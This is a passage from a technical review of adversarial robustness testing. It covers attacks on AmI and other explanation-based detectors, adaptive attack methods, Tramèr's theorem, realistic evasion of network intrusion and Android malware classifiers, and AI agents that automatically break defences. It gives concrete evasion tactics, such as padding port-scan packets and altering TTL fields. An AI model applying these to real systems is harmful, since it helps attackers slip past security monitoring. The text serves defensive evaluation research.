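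For security, the second usually matters more. AmI's code is public, so an attacker can run all 25 attempts on a private copy and submit only the image that works. An attacker who can only query a live system would set off about 24 alarms before succeeding. If the system locked the account after three failures, the attacker's chance of success would be about 8%. But AmI also rejects one honest user in ten, so its operator would be under pressure to allow more retries.

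Carlini calls the attack oblivious to the defence. He did make each image without using the detector, but he used the detector's output to choose which image to keep. The attack is therefore slightly stronger than the oblivious attacks in the original tests, which didn't select images this way, but much weaker than one that optimises an image against both networks. Carlini expected such an attack to be far more efficient but didn't run it.

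His result has two other limits. He counted an attack as successful if it produced any wrong name, which is enough for someone avoiding recognition but not for someone trying to unlock a particular person's phone. He also doesn't say how many faces he attacked.

### The 2023 reply

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), who had not worked on the original detector, tried to reproduce both papers in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They object that the original paper leaves β undefined. The original paper gives a formula and a value of 60, but doesn't explain what β is for or how sensitive the results are to it.

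With β at 60, their detection rates were between 0.19 and 0.66, far below the published range of 0.85 to 1.00. They could match the published rates only by tuning β separately for each attack. When they generated adversarial images with Carlini's code, AmI detected the images with β at 5. They conclude that AmI can still detect Carlini's attack if the hyperparameter (a setting the designer picks by hand) is chosen differently.

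The first finding damages AmI more than the second helps it. An operator doesn't know which attack is coming, so they can't tune β to match it. Tuning on adversarial images also gives up one of AmI's advantages, that it needs no prior knowledge of the attack. Tao and colleagues had chosen β = 60 using 100 ordinary images and no adversarial ones. If the true detection rate at that setting is 0.66 or lower, an attacker who retries would typically need only one or two attempts instead of 25.

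The second finding comes from a weak test, because Ma and colleagues did not make the images against the version that caught them. Carlini's method selects images that happen to fool two particular networks. Changing β from 60 to 5 replaces one of those networks, and there is little reason to expect the same images to fool the new one. The original AmI already caught about 97% of Carlini's attempts before selection, so catching images selected against a different version shows little. An attacker facing the β = 5 version would repeat the search against it. Even if that version missed only 1% of attempts, half of these searches would succeed within 69 tries.

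They also didn't report a false positive rate for β = 5. Without one, the detections can't be interpreted, because AmI flags any disagreement between its two networks. If the second network gave everyone an arbitrary name, AmI would catch nearly every adversarial image but also reject nearly every honest user. Strengthening too many neurons had already raised the false positive rate in the original tests, to 20.4% and 30.6% for the versions with looser criteria. Lowering β strengthens the same neurons more, so it would probably also raise the rate above 9.9%, but nobody has reported by how much.

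### The 2025 follow-up

Two of the three researchers who wrote the reply also wrote the March 2025 follow-up, which found that AmI's results depend on the operating system and software framework as well as β. They still call AmI a promising idea, but say this dependence limits its practical use.

AmI's results change with the operating system, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. The low detection rates at β = 60 may come partly from different software, so they don't prove that the original figures were wrong. But an operator who installs AmI can't rely on those figures either. One plausible cause of the variation is that software packages differ slightly in how they load and resize images or round numbers. AmI checks only whether two labels match, so a tiny numerical difference can change the result for an image near a decision boundary.

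Some later work leaves out the dispute. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), for example, describes AmI as robust against a wide range of attacks and doesn't cite Carlini's test.

### What a decisive test would have reported

The table sets out what each paper measured. The 97% is the estimate from Carlini's median.

| | Tao and colleagues, β = 60 | Carlini | Ma and colleagues, β = 5 |
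|---|---|---|---|
| Images made without using the detector | 94% caught | About 97% of attempts caught | – |
| Images selected to escape this version | Not tested | All escaped, after a median of 25 attempts | Not tested |
| Images selected to escape another version | Not tested | Not tested | Caught |
| False positive rate | 9.9% | 9.9%, from the original paper | Not reported |

Tao and colleagues showed that AmI beat feature squeezing on a fixed set of images, at least with their own software. Carlini showed that an attacker who can retry will get past the version he tested, even with very small changes to the image. Ma and colleagues showed that the published detection rates depend heavily on β, and that Carlini's images don't automatically defeat every version of AmI.

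To settle whether the detector works with β = 5, a researcher would first fix β, the operating system and the framework, and measure the false positive rate on new photographs. They would then repeat Carlini's search against that version and report the share of faces on which it succeeds after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, both when any wrong identity counts and when the match must be to a chosen person. Next, they should try an attack that optimises the image against both networks. Even that might miss a weakness, since Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

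Ma and colleagues would have a strong case if these attacks failed and the false positive rate stayed near 10%, but catching Carlini's images would mean little if the rate rose to 50%. Testing the idea behind AmI would take one more experiment, replacing the witnesses with random neurons and adjusting the settings to give the same false positive rate. If the random version caught as many attacks, AmI's detections would not depend on eyes, noses and mouths.

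## Testing with attacks designed for the detector

When a researcher's attack on their own detector fails, either the detector is strong or the attack was badly built, and it has proved difficult to tell which. In 2017 hardly any designers had tested their defences with attacks designed specifically for those defences. By 2020 nearly all did, yet Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen defences they tried, using simpler attacks than the designers had used. Leading conferences had accepted all thirteen. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one.

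These failures suggest that the tester should start by writing down the threat model and fixing the false positive rate. Each attack must target the whole defence, and it counts as successful only if the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector doesn't flag it. The tester then takes the worst result for each input across all attacks, and investigates any attack that failed.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues include most of these rules in their checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn against applying it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest known defences, doesn't satisfy them all.

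### The threat model and the threshold

Without a threat model, no experiment can contradict the designer's claim. The threat model should also state which errors count. In malware detection, for example, the attacker usually wants a malicious file labelled benign, and the reverse error may not matter. An attack has to stay within the stated limits. If a designer claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful attack of size 3 is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim.

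The checklist assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each decision meet both conditions. A secret choice of explanation method is less suitable, because the defender would have to train a new detector on different explanations after a leak.

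Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know the detector exists, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows its design but has to train a copy on other data. Attacks made on the copy often worked on the original too. For one detector, they split the training data evenly between attacker and defender, and 98% of the attacks made on the attacker's copy also worked on the defender's model.

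Evaluators should fix the detector's threshold before the attack begins. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. If half the inputs are adversarial, 60% accuracy could mean that it catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it catches all of them and flags 80% of ordinary inputs. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, though a busy network needs a much lower false positive rate.

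### Counting end-to-end success

Suppose the tester attacks n inputs that the classifier normally gets right. Let x′ᵢ be the altered version of input i, cᵢ its true class, s the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold. The end-to-end attack success is

E = (1/n) × the number of inputs with f(x′ᵢ) ≠ cᵢ and s(x′ᵢ) ≤ τ

Both conditions must hold for the same altered input, so E depends on which attempts the detector flags, not just how many. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts fool the classifier, and the detector flags 60 of the 100. E is 0% if the detector flags exactly the 60 that fooled the classifier, but 40% if it flags the 40 that failed and only 20 of those that succeeded.

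An adaptive attack often fools the classifier on fewer inputs than an oblivious one, because it also has to evade the detector, but it can still be the stronger attack. If an oblivious attack always fools the classifier but the detector catches it 95% of the time, its E is 5%. If an adaptive attack fools the classifier on 70% of inputs and the detector catches 20% of those, its E is 56%.

A real attacker can try several methods and submit whichever result works, so the tester should count an input as lost if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on inputs 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on inputs 31 to 70, each has a 40% success rate, but an attacker who uses both succeeds on 70%. Running several near-copies of one attack, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, adds little. The checklist recommends combining gradient attacks with attacks that only query the model, attacks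 made on a substitute model, and random noise.

### Aiming at the classifier and the detector together

Several of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested used a second neural network to recognise adversarial images. One of these caught 98% of oblivious attacks on handwritten digits. To attack it, they combined the two networks into one with an extra class, "adversarial". If Z(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for class j, and D(x) is the detector's output, positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets the score

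(D(x) + 1) × maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

As long as the highest class score is positive, the combined network picks the extra class exactly when the detector flags the input. An ordinary attack that pushes the combined network towards a real but wrong class therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

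Another of the ten detectors used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, as some explanation-based detectors do. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which also didn't take the detector into account, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. The combined attack defeated it completely, with changes to the images too small to see.

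The attacker also needs an objective that improves only when the attack gets closer to succeeding. Tramèr and colleagues found that many designers had used objectives without this property, so even a perfect search could have ended in failure. The port-scanning example shows how this can happen. With heavy padding, the flow scored 0.3 on the classifier and lay 0.31 from the line of normal explanations, so the detector caught it. With lighter padding, it scored 0.45 and lay 0.15 from the line, and passed both tests. An attacker who minimises the classifier's score plus half the distance gets 0.455 for the heavy padding and 0.525 for the light, and so prefers the flow that gets caught. A better objective is

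max(f(x) − 0.5, 0) + λ · max(s(x) − τ, 0)

where λ is any positive weight. With the detector's threshold of τ = 0.2, this is zero for the light padding and positive for the heavy. It gives no credit for fooling the classifier by more than necessary.

Tramèr and colleagues also bypassed many detectors by changing the adversarial input until its activations at some inner layer matched those of an unaltered example of the wrong class. An attacker who did this at the second-to-last layer would also match the SHAP signature that Fidel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector uses, without computing any SHAP values.

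### Finding out why an attack failed

One of the ten detectors ran the classifier repeatedly with random neurons switched off and flagged an image if the predictions varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. A designer who stopped testing there might have reported a partial success.

Carlini and Wagner instead traced the problem to their objective, which combined the classifier's raw scores with a measure of variation based on probabilities. The two can differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight could balance them. They dropped the measure of variation, took a sample of the randomly thinned networks, and searched for an image that all of them assigned to the wrong class. If every thinned network agrees, the predictions hardly vary and the detector has nothing to flag. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

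The detector did make the attack harder. On handwritten digits, the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10, it rose fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

A tester should also find out why a detector succeeds. Another of the ten detectors appeared to find a statistical difference between ordinary and adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border of the images, where the pixels of ordinary digits are almost always black and the attacks had left faint marks. An attacker could leave the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. A network detector that relies on a feature that hardly varies in ordinary traffic may have the same weakness.

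The checklist includes several tests that can reveal a faulty attack:

| Test | Expected result | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many small steps with one large step | Many steps succeed more often | Wrong step size or misleading gradients |
| Double the number of steps | Success rate stays the same | The attack stopped too early |
| Raise the limit ε | Success rises, eventually to 100% | The attack has a bug |
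| Try attacks that don't use gradients | They succeed less often | The gradients are misleading |
| Hold the defence's random choices fixed | The attack succeeds | The attack fails for a reason other than randomness |
| Remove the defence | The attack succeeds | The attack doesn't work on this model at all |

The attack's success rate should reach 100% when ε is large enough, because the attacker can then replace the input with an ordinary example of the wrong class. A detector with a 1% false positive rate accepts 99% of such examples, and the attacker only has to choose one of those.

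### Explainers that make a weak detector look strong

An attacker using gradients needs to calculate how the suspicion score changes with the input, which depends on how the explanation changes. Many explanation methods make this hard. Kernel SHAP and LIME, for example, return attributions without a gradient. If the classifier is a set of decision trees, its output jumps from one value to another, and so do the attributions.

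A gradient attack can fail even when the explanation is a gradient map. Many neural networks are made of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so the class scores are linear within a small region around any input. The gradient map is therefore constant in that region, and its derivative is zero. This gives PGD no direction for changing the map, though a slightly larger step might change it a lot.

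Security researchers call this gradient masking. It interferes with the search for inputs that evade the detector, but those inputs still exist. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an input made the outputs change abruptly.

If part of a defence is hard to differentiate, an attacker can use a standard workaround called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real defence to see its output but replaces that part with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Against a detector based on Kernel SHAP, the approximation might be Deep SHAP or Integrated Gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. An attacker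 can also rely only on queries to the suspicion score, or make many ordinary adversarial inputs and keep one that escapes detection. Carlini used the second method to beat AmI.

Slow explanations also mean that researchers can seldom run a thorough attack. For a flow with 39 features, an attacker without access to gradients could estimate them by changing each feature slightly in turn. This takes 40 explanations per step, or 40,000 for an attack of 1,000 steps. At the 65 ms that El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured for one SHAP explanation of a neural network, the attack takes 43 minutes per flow, or 30 days for 1,000 flows on one machine. A researcher might cut the attack to 20 steps and find that it fails, but a real attacker may need only one flow to get through and could easily spend 43 minutes on it.

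A defence that uses image-generating models to remove adversarial changes from pictures also seemed robust in early tests. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, those tests used approximate gradients and too few random draws. When Kassis and colleagues calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough draws, the defence's apparent robustness collapsed. A poor approximation can thus mislead a tester as badly as a missing gradient. For a detector with a slow explainer, one precaution that takes little computation is to attack a copy that uses a faster explanation method, then try the resulting inputs on the real detector.

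### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered inputs is closer in difficulty to classifying them correctly than it seems. Designers often turn to detection because it seems easier.

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system, which either gives an input a label or rejects it. The system is robust on an input x at distance ε if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every other point within ε of x. From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust on x at distance ε/2. It works as follows:

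1. Run the system on the input x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search within ε/2 of x̂ for any point that the system accepts, and output the label of that point. If there is none, guess.

To see why the label is right, let ε = 8/255. The new classifier has to withstand changes of up to 4/255.

1. The attacker moves x by at most 4/255 to get x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within 8/255 of x.
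2. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches everything within 4/255 of x̂. The clean original x is in that region, and the system accepts it, so the search always has something to find.
3. The search may find a different accepted point, x′, first. This point is at most 4/255 from x̂, and x̂ is at most 4/255 from x, so x′ is at most 8/255 from x.
4. Within 8/255 of x, the system accepts only points that it labels correctly. The label of x′ is therefore correct.

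The original image might be a single pixel with a brightness of 100, which the attacker raises to 104. The classifier searches from 100 to 108 and might find that the system accepts 107. Since 107 is within 8 of the original, the label the system gives it must be right.

If the system is robust on 90% of inputs at 8/255, the new classifier is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. Error-correcting codes work similarly. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

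Tramèr also proves the reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2 of it, and this detector is robust at ε. Rejecting inputs therefore lets a defender withstand changes about twice as large, but it takes a great deal of computation.

### Checking published claims against the theorem

The theorem lets a reader compare a detector with the best known classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. The share of inputs on which a system isn't robust is at most the sum of the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is 95% accurate, and its detector is said to catch 95% of all attacks within 8/255 at a 5% false positive rate. These fairly ordinary-looking figures imply robustness on at least 85% of images, and hence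 a classifier that is at least 85% robust at 4/255. That would beat the best classifier known in 2022 without extra training data, which was about 79% robust.

Tramèr applied this check to fourteen published detectors. The claims for twelve of them implied classifiers far better than the best known at the time. The table gives examples from Ma and Liu, Miller et al., Raghuram et al., Roth et al., and Jha et al.

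| Detector | Images | Limit ε | Implied robustness at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% or more | 85% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% or more | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% or more | 10% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% or more | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% or more | 55% |

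Raghuram and colleagues tested their detector with an adaptive attack. On handwritten digits, they allowed changes larger than the average distance between an image of one digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that much freedom could turn a 4 into a real 9, and no detector could reliably flag a real 9 as an attack, so their attack must have been weak.

Jha and colleagues' detector uses attributions, and their claim about it is modest enough to pass the check. Passing doesn't show that the detector works. Roth and colleagues' claim about their own detector also passed, but Tramèr and colleagues broke that detector along with twelve other defences.

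A claim that fails the check could still be true. The search in the second step may be impossible to carry out on a large neural network, so a good detector doesn't necessarily provide a usable classifier. Tramèr argues that the implied classifiers would still be surprising, because the main obstacle to robust classification seems to be a shortage of training data, which nobody knows how to overcome with extra computation alone. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images against perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector was provably robust on 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255.

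Most of the fourteen papers reported results only for fixed attacks, but Tramèr read those results as claims about every attack within the limit. A designer who claims only that a detector catches today's FGSM images at some rate isn't implying anything about robust classification. The check also needs a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so it can't be applied to a paper that reports only an AUC.

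The theorem's main limitation for security data is its measure of distance. The proof only works if distances are the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality, under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. If an attacker can only add features to an Android app, as in Melis and colleagues' tests, the classifier would have to search for the original app by removing features. It might remove some of the app's own features and arrive at a version that no attacker could have produced, which the detector's robustness doesn't cover. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good detector for that kind of attack, but it gives no reason to expect one.

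### Whether AI agents can build the attacks

Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues argued that it could not be automated. Two of them later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that measures how far AI agents can do it. Agents received the code of published image defences and had to produce adversarial images that beat them. A defence counted as broken if the attack at least halved its normal accuracy. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set that teachers had rewritten as clear, simple exercises.

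An earlier version of the benchmark (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had 51 real implementations and 24 exercises, and split the work into four steps, which shows where agents got stuck. The best agent on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and built a working FGSM attack on 13 and a working PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

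An agent's failure may therefore have little to do with how robust a defence is. An explanation-based detector with a sampled, non-differentiable explainer would be hard to attack at the same step where many attempts stopped, so an agent's failure to break it would be very weak evidence of robustness. A successful attack by an agent, however, counts as much against a defence as one by a person, because anyone can check the images.

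Agents have quickly become better at breaking defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4, released less than a year later, broke 30%. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attack algorithms for language models, mainly by recombining existing ideas, and these outperformed more than 30 published ones. The paper proposes that testing a defence should include at least this kind of automated research. It would suit explanation-based detectors well, because success is easy to measure and an agent can try far more objectives and approximations than a human designer would have time for.

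### The argument that testing is getting harder

Better attackers improve a test only if people agree on what counts as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on language models has made this harder to agree on. An attacker can change an image only within a fixed limit, and a classifier's wrong label is easy to recognise, but an attacker can write anything to a language model, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful.

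Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which can be wrong or open to attack itself. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence whose filter is similar to this judge model may miss the same harmful answers and still score almost perfectly. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test.

Their argument applies to prompt screening much more than to intrusion and malware detection, where the classifier still gives a simple label.

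Rando and colleagues also objected that automated attacks on language models were weak, and that people still found the best ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly describes the automated attacks of the time as slow, expensive and routinely worse than attacks by human experts. *Claudini* has since weakened that objection, but better attack algorithms don't resolve how to define harm.

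Cost may also discourage outside testing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had defeated more than 50 defences from leading conferences, but it predicts fewer such re-tests for language models because they are so expensive to attack. Re-tests were already scarce in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues counted about one for every ten papers proposing a defence. Missing code makes re-tests scarcer because testers must first rebuild the defence, as Carlini and Wagner did for seven of the ten detectors they broke. The designer of an explanation-based detector would need to release the code, the classifier, the explainer's settings, the background data and the threshold, because changing any of these can change which inputs the detector flags.

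## Making test attacks realistic for network traffic and malware

Even an attack designed for the detector proves little if nobody could send the input it produces. Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, so PGD's output is valid too, but many combinations of flow or malware features match no possible flow or program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers calculated from a flow or program, from problem-space attacks, which change the flow or program itself. Attackers usually can't reverse that calculation, so after finding a promising set of numbers, they still have to build a flow or program that produces them.

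### A flow that cannot exist

Suppose a port scan sends ten 60-byte packets, or 600 bytes in total. An intrusion detector scores the flow 0.9 and raises an alarm at 0.5. The score falls by 0.01 for every byte added to the mean packet size and rises by 0.0005 for every byte added to the total.

A feature-space attack raises the mean packet size from 60 to 110 bytes but leaves the packet count at ten and the total at 600 bytes. The score falls to 0.4, so the attack appears to succeed. But no flow can have these three values, because ten packets with a mean of 110 bytes contain 1,100 bytes.

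A real attacker would pad each packet with 50 bytes of junk. This raises the mean to 110, but it also raises the total by 500 bytes, which adds 0.25 to the score. The score is then 0.65, so the flow still triggers the alarm. The attacker has to add more than 80 bytes to each packet to get below 0.5, whereas the feature-space attack needed just over 40. Sending fewer packets would lower the total, but the scan would then cover fewer ports.

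The impossible flow is also much easier to detect. A rule that checks whether the packet count times the mean size equals the total bytes would catch every flow of this kind and never flag an ordinary one, giving an AUC of 1, but it would miss every padded scan. An explanation-based detector can learn the same rule indirectly. In real ten-packet flows, whenever the attribution of mean size falls by 0.5, the attribution of total bytes rises by 0.25. The feature-space attack changes only the attribution of mean size, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary explanations would reconstruct that combination badly.

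This can greatly inflate a published detection rate. If 80% of the test attacks are impossible flows, and a detector catches all of those but only 20% of the possible ones, its reported detection rate is 84%, but it would catch only 20% of real attacks.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much more often attacks fool the classifier when they can produce invalid network flows. With ε = 0.1, FGSM succeeded 63.7% of the time and PGD 74.6%. After they repaired the altered flows to obey rules such as maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum, the rates fell to 51.5% and 58.8%, a loss of about a fifth of the successes. Searching only among valid flows from the start would probably work better than repairing invalid ones afterwards, but they left that search to future work.

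### What makes an attack possible

An attack can pass such arithmetic checks and still be unrealistic. Pierazzi and colleagues give four conditions that the designer of a problem-space attack should spell out. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the port scan.

| Condition | Meaning | For the padded scan |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker is able to make the change | The scanner can pad its own packets but not the target's replies |
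| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job | The packets must still probe the same ports |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The padding should resemble real data |
| Robustness to preprocessing | Automatic cleaning doesn't undo the change | The padding must survive any filter placed before the classifier |

Meeting these conditions often changes features the attacker didn't mean to change, such as the scan's total bytes. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. They can help or hurt the attack, and for software they are usually impossible to calculate in advance.

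The researchers built an attack on Android malware classifiers that meets all four conditions. It takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into a malicious one. Each piece sits behind a check that always fails, so it never runs and the malware behaves as before. The check is written so that automatic analysis can't easily tell that the code is dead and remove it. To keep the app plausible, each inserted piece may add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous.

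They tested the attack on about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, using two linear classifiers based on Drebin's features: an ordinary support vector machine and a classifier with capped weights. Every malicious app that the tool could process without a software error evaded both. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The attacker knew everything about the classifier, and there was no separate detector.

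Evading the capped classifier required the attacker to add more features. But one piece of transplanted code brings many features with it, and the finished apps were similar in size and complexity to those made to evade the ordinary classifier. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates how much the cap helps. Melis and colleagues had measured robustness against attacks that add a set number of features, so this conclusion weakens the case for choosing classifiers by how evenly they spread their attributions.

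### Explanations as a guide for the attacker

Attackers can also use explanations to choose which features to change. *When Explanations Help Attackers* (Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a neural network that reads six fields from each of the first ten packets of a flow: packet length, time since the previous packet, direction, TCP window size, control flags and time-to-live (TTL). Each router on the path reduces the TTL by one, so that lost packets eventually disappear.

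The researchers computed Deep SHAP values for 100 malicious flows and found that the TTL of the fourth packet mattered most. They then took 100 other malicious flows and changed this TTL in steps until the classifier classified the flow as harmless. This worked for 94% of them. For comparison, they tried changing up to three randomly chosen fields per flow, one at a time, and succeeded on 54%.

The random attack used the flows from the SHAP analysis and the guided attack used new ones, so the two success rates don't come from the same test. The gap also depends on the limit of three tries. A 54% success rate after three tries means each random choice worked about 23% of the time. If that chance stayed the same, eleven random choices would succeed on about 94% of flows. So the explanations mainly reduced the number of tries the attacker needed, which matters if each failed try raises an alarm.

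Mangiacapre and colleagues kept each field within its permitted range, but they changed recorded values and didn't send the altered packets over a network. Whether a real attacker could make the same changes depends on the field:

- **TTL:** A sender can set any value up to 255, so a high TTL in one of the attacker's own packets is valid. In a normal TCP connection, the side that opens the connection usually sends the fourth packet, but the target sends the second. Changing the second packet's TTL also worked every time, but an attacker at the other end can't normally do that.
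- **Window size:** Any value within the range is valid, but this field tells the other side how much data it may send. A bad choice could stall the connection.
- **Control flags:** These open, close and reset connections, so changing them can easily stop the attack from working. Random flag changes to several packets evaded detection every time, but the study doesn't show that the connections would have survived.

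The researchers filled missing packets in short flows with zeros, but they don't say whether they excluded flows with fewer than four packets from the attack. Giving a TTL to a fourth packet that was never sent would create another impossible flow.

Even the valid changes would look odd. Most harmless flows in the data had a TTL of 128 in the fourth packet, and no malicious flow did, yet the attacker had to set the TTL well above 128 to fool the classifier. A simple rule can easily spot one packet with a much higher TTL than the others from the same machine, without using model explanations.

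### Tools that build valid traffic

One way to avoid impossible flows is to make the attack search for packets. PANTS, described by Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, combines an ordinary attack with a solver, a program that finds values meeting a set of conditions or reports that none exist. The conditions cover how the features are calculated, what the attacker can change and what the traffic must still do. It works as follows:

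1. An attack such as PGD proposes feature values that would fool the classifier.
2. PANTS ranks the features by how much the attack changed them.
3. The solver looks for a packet sequence that matches the top feature and meets all the conditions.
4. PANTS adds the next feature and asks again, dropping any feature that makes the problem unsolvable.
5. It recalculates all the features from the packets and checks that the classifier really gets the flow wrong.

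Suppose PGD proposes a mean of 150 bytes for the port scan and leaves the total at 600. The solver can reach the mean by padding each packet with 90 bytes, but it can't also keep the total at 600, so PANTS drops the proposed total. The recalculated flow has 1,500 bytes and a score of 0.45, so the attack succeeds. If PGD had proposed a mean of 110, the last step would have rejected the flow, because its real score is 0.65.

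Jin and Apostolaki tested two attackers. One controls an end of the connection and can delay packets, pad up to 20% of them and add up to 20 new ones. The other controls a device along the path and can only delay packets. Neither may lengthen the flow by more than 20%, a proxy for requiring that the application still work. Across all tests, PANTS fooled the classifier on a median of 35.3% of flows, compared with 19.6% for Amoeba, which learns by trial and error, and 10.3% for BAP, which trains a network to generate changes. Against classifiers that identify which app produced the traffic, the attacker at the end of the connection did far better, with success rates of 81% to almost 100% on three kinds of neural network.

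Valid attacks were also more useful for training. Adding flows from PANTS to the training data made the classifiers 52.7% more robust on average without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 21.8% for flows from Amoeba. In the app-identification test, adding PGD's unrestricted feature values didn't help.

These tests covered VPN detection, app identification and video quality, so PANTS's success rate against an intrusion detector is unknown. The solver also leaves the other side's packets unchanged, though a real server might reply differently to padded or delayed requests. Replaying some of the flows against a live server would show whether it does.

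In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, posted on Research Square, Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi create attacks on a substitute neural network and then correct the feature values. Their framework removes negative values, restores the order of related features, pulls extreme values back into the range of the training data and checks for impossible combinations of TCP flags. This takes little computation, but the framework never builds a packet sequence, so it can't guarantee that a flow with those feature values exists.

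They tested four classifiers on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset of simulated office traffic. The table gives accuracy with ε = 0.03.

| Classifier | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.9% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Logistic regression | 96.1% | 74.4% | 75.4% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 98.2% | 71.0% | 35.0% |
| Convolutional network | 94.1% | 72.5% | 80.5% |

Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi describe the random forest as consistently robust, but its accuracy was 80.49% for both attacks at all three values of ε they tried. About 80% of the flows in CIC-IDS-2017 are harmless, so a classifier that called every altered flow harmless would get about the same score while missing every attack. Their test on a later dataset suggests the same problem, since 72.6% of its flows were harmless and the random forest's accuracy was 72.0% with or without an attack. Reporting the share of malicious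 flows that the attacks caused the classifier to label harmless would show whether it was robust.

### Flaws in the datasets

A valid attack can still give a misleading result if the dataset makes the task too easy. Real traffic is private and hard to label, so researchers mostly use traffic recorded on test networks, where scripts carry out the attacks. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined seven of these datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found serious design faults in all of them.

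Datasets often contain features that identify attacks for reasons unrelated to what the attacks do. In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and TTL alone separate malicious from harmless flows with 98% accuracy, apparently because the machines that produced the two kinds of traffic ran different operating systems. Mangiacapre and colleagues used a different dataset, but their classifier's reliance on TTL may have a similar cause.

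Such a feature makes attacks look stronger than they are. An earlier team used UNSW-NB15 to test AJSMA, an attack designed to respect the rules of network data. It always fooled the neural network it targeted, but succeeded only 79% of the time on average when transferred to other neural networks and 17% on decision trees. Flood and colleagues switched every malicious flow to the UDP protocol and gave it a typical harmless TTL. This succeeded every time on every model, without using gradients. Relying on such a feature can also make a detector look better than it is. If the classifier relies on TTL, attacks will tend to change TTL, and a detector can score well by watching that feature alone.

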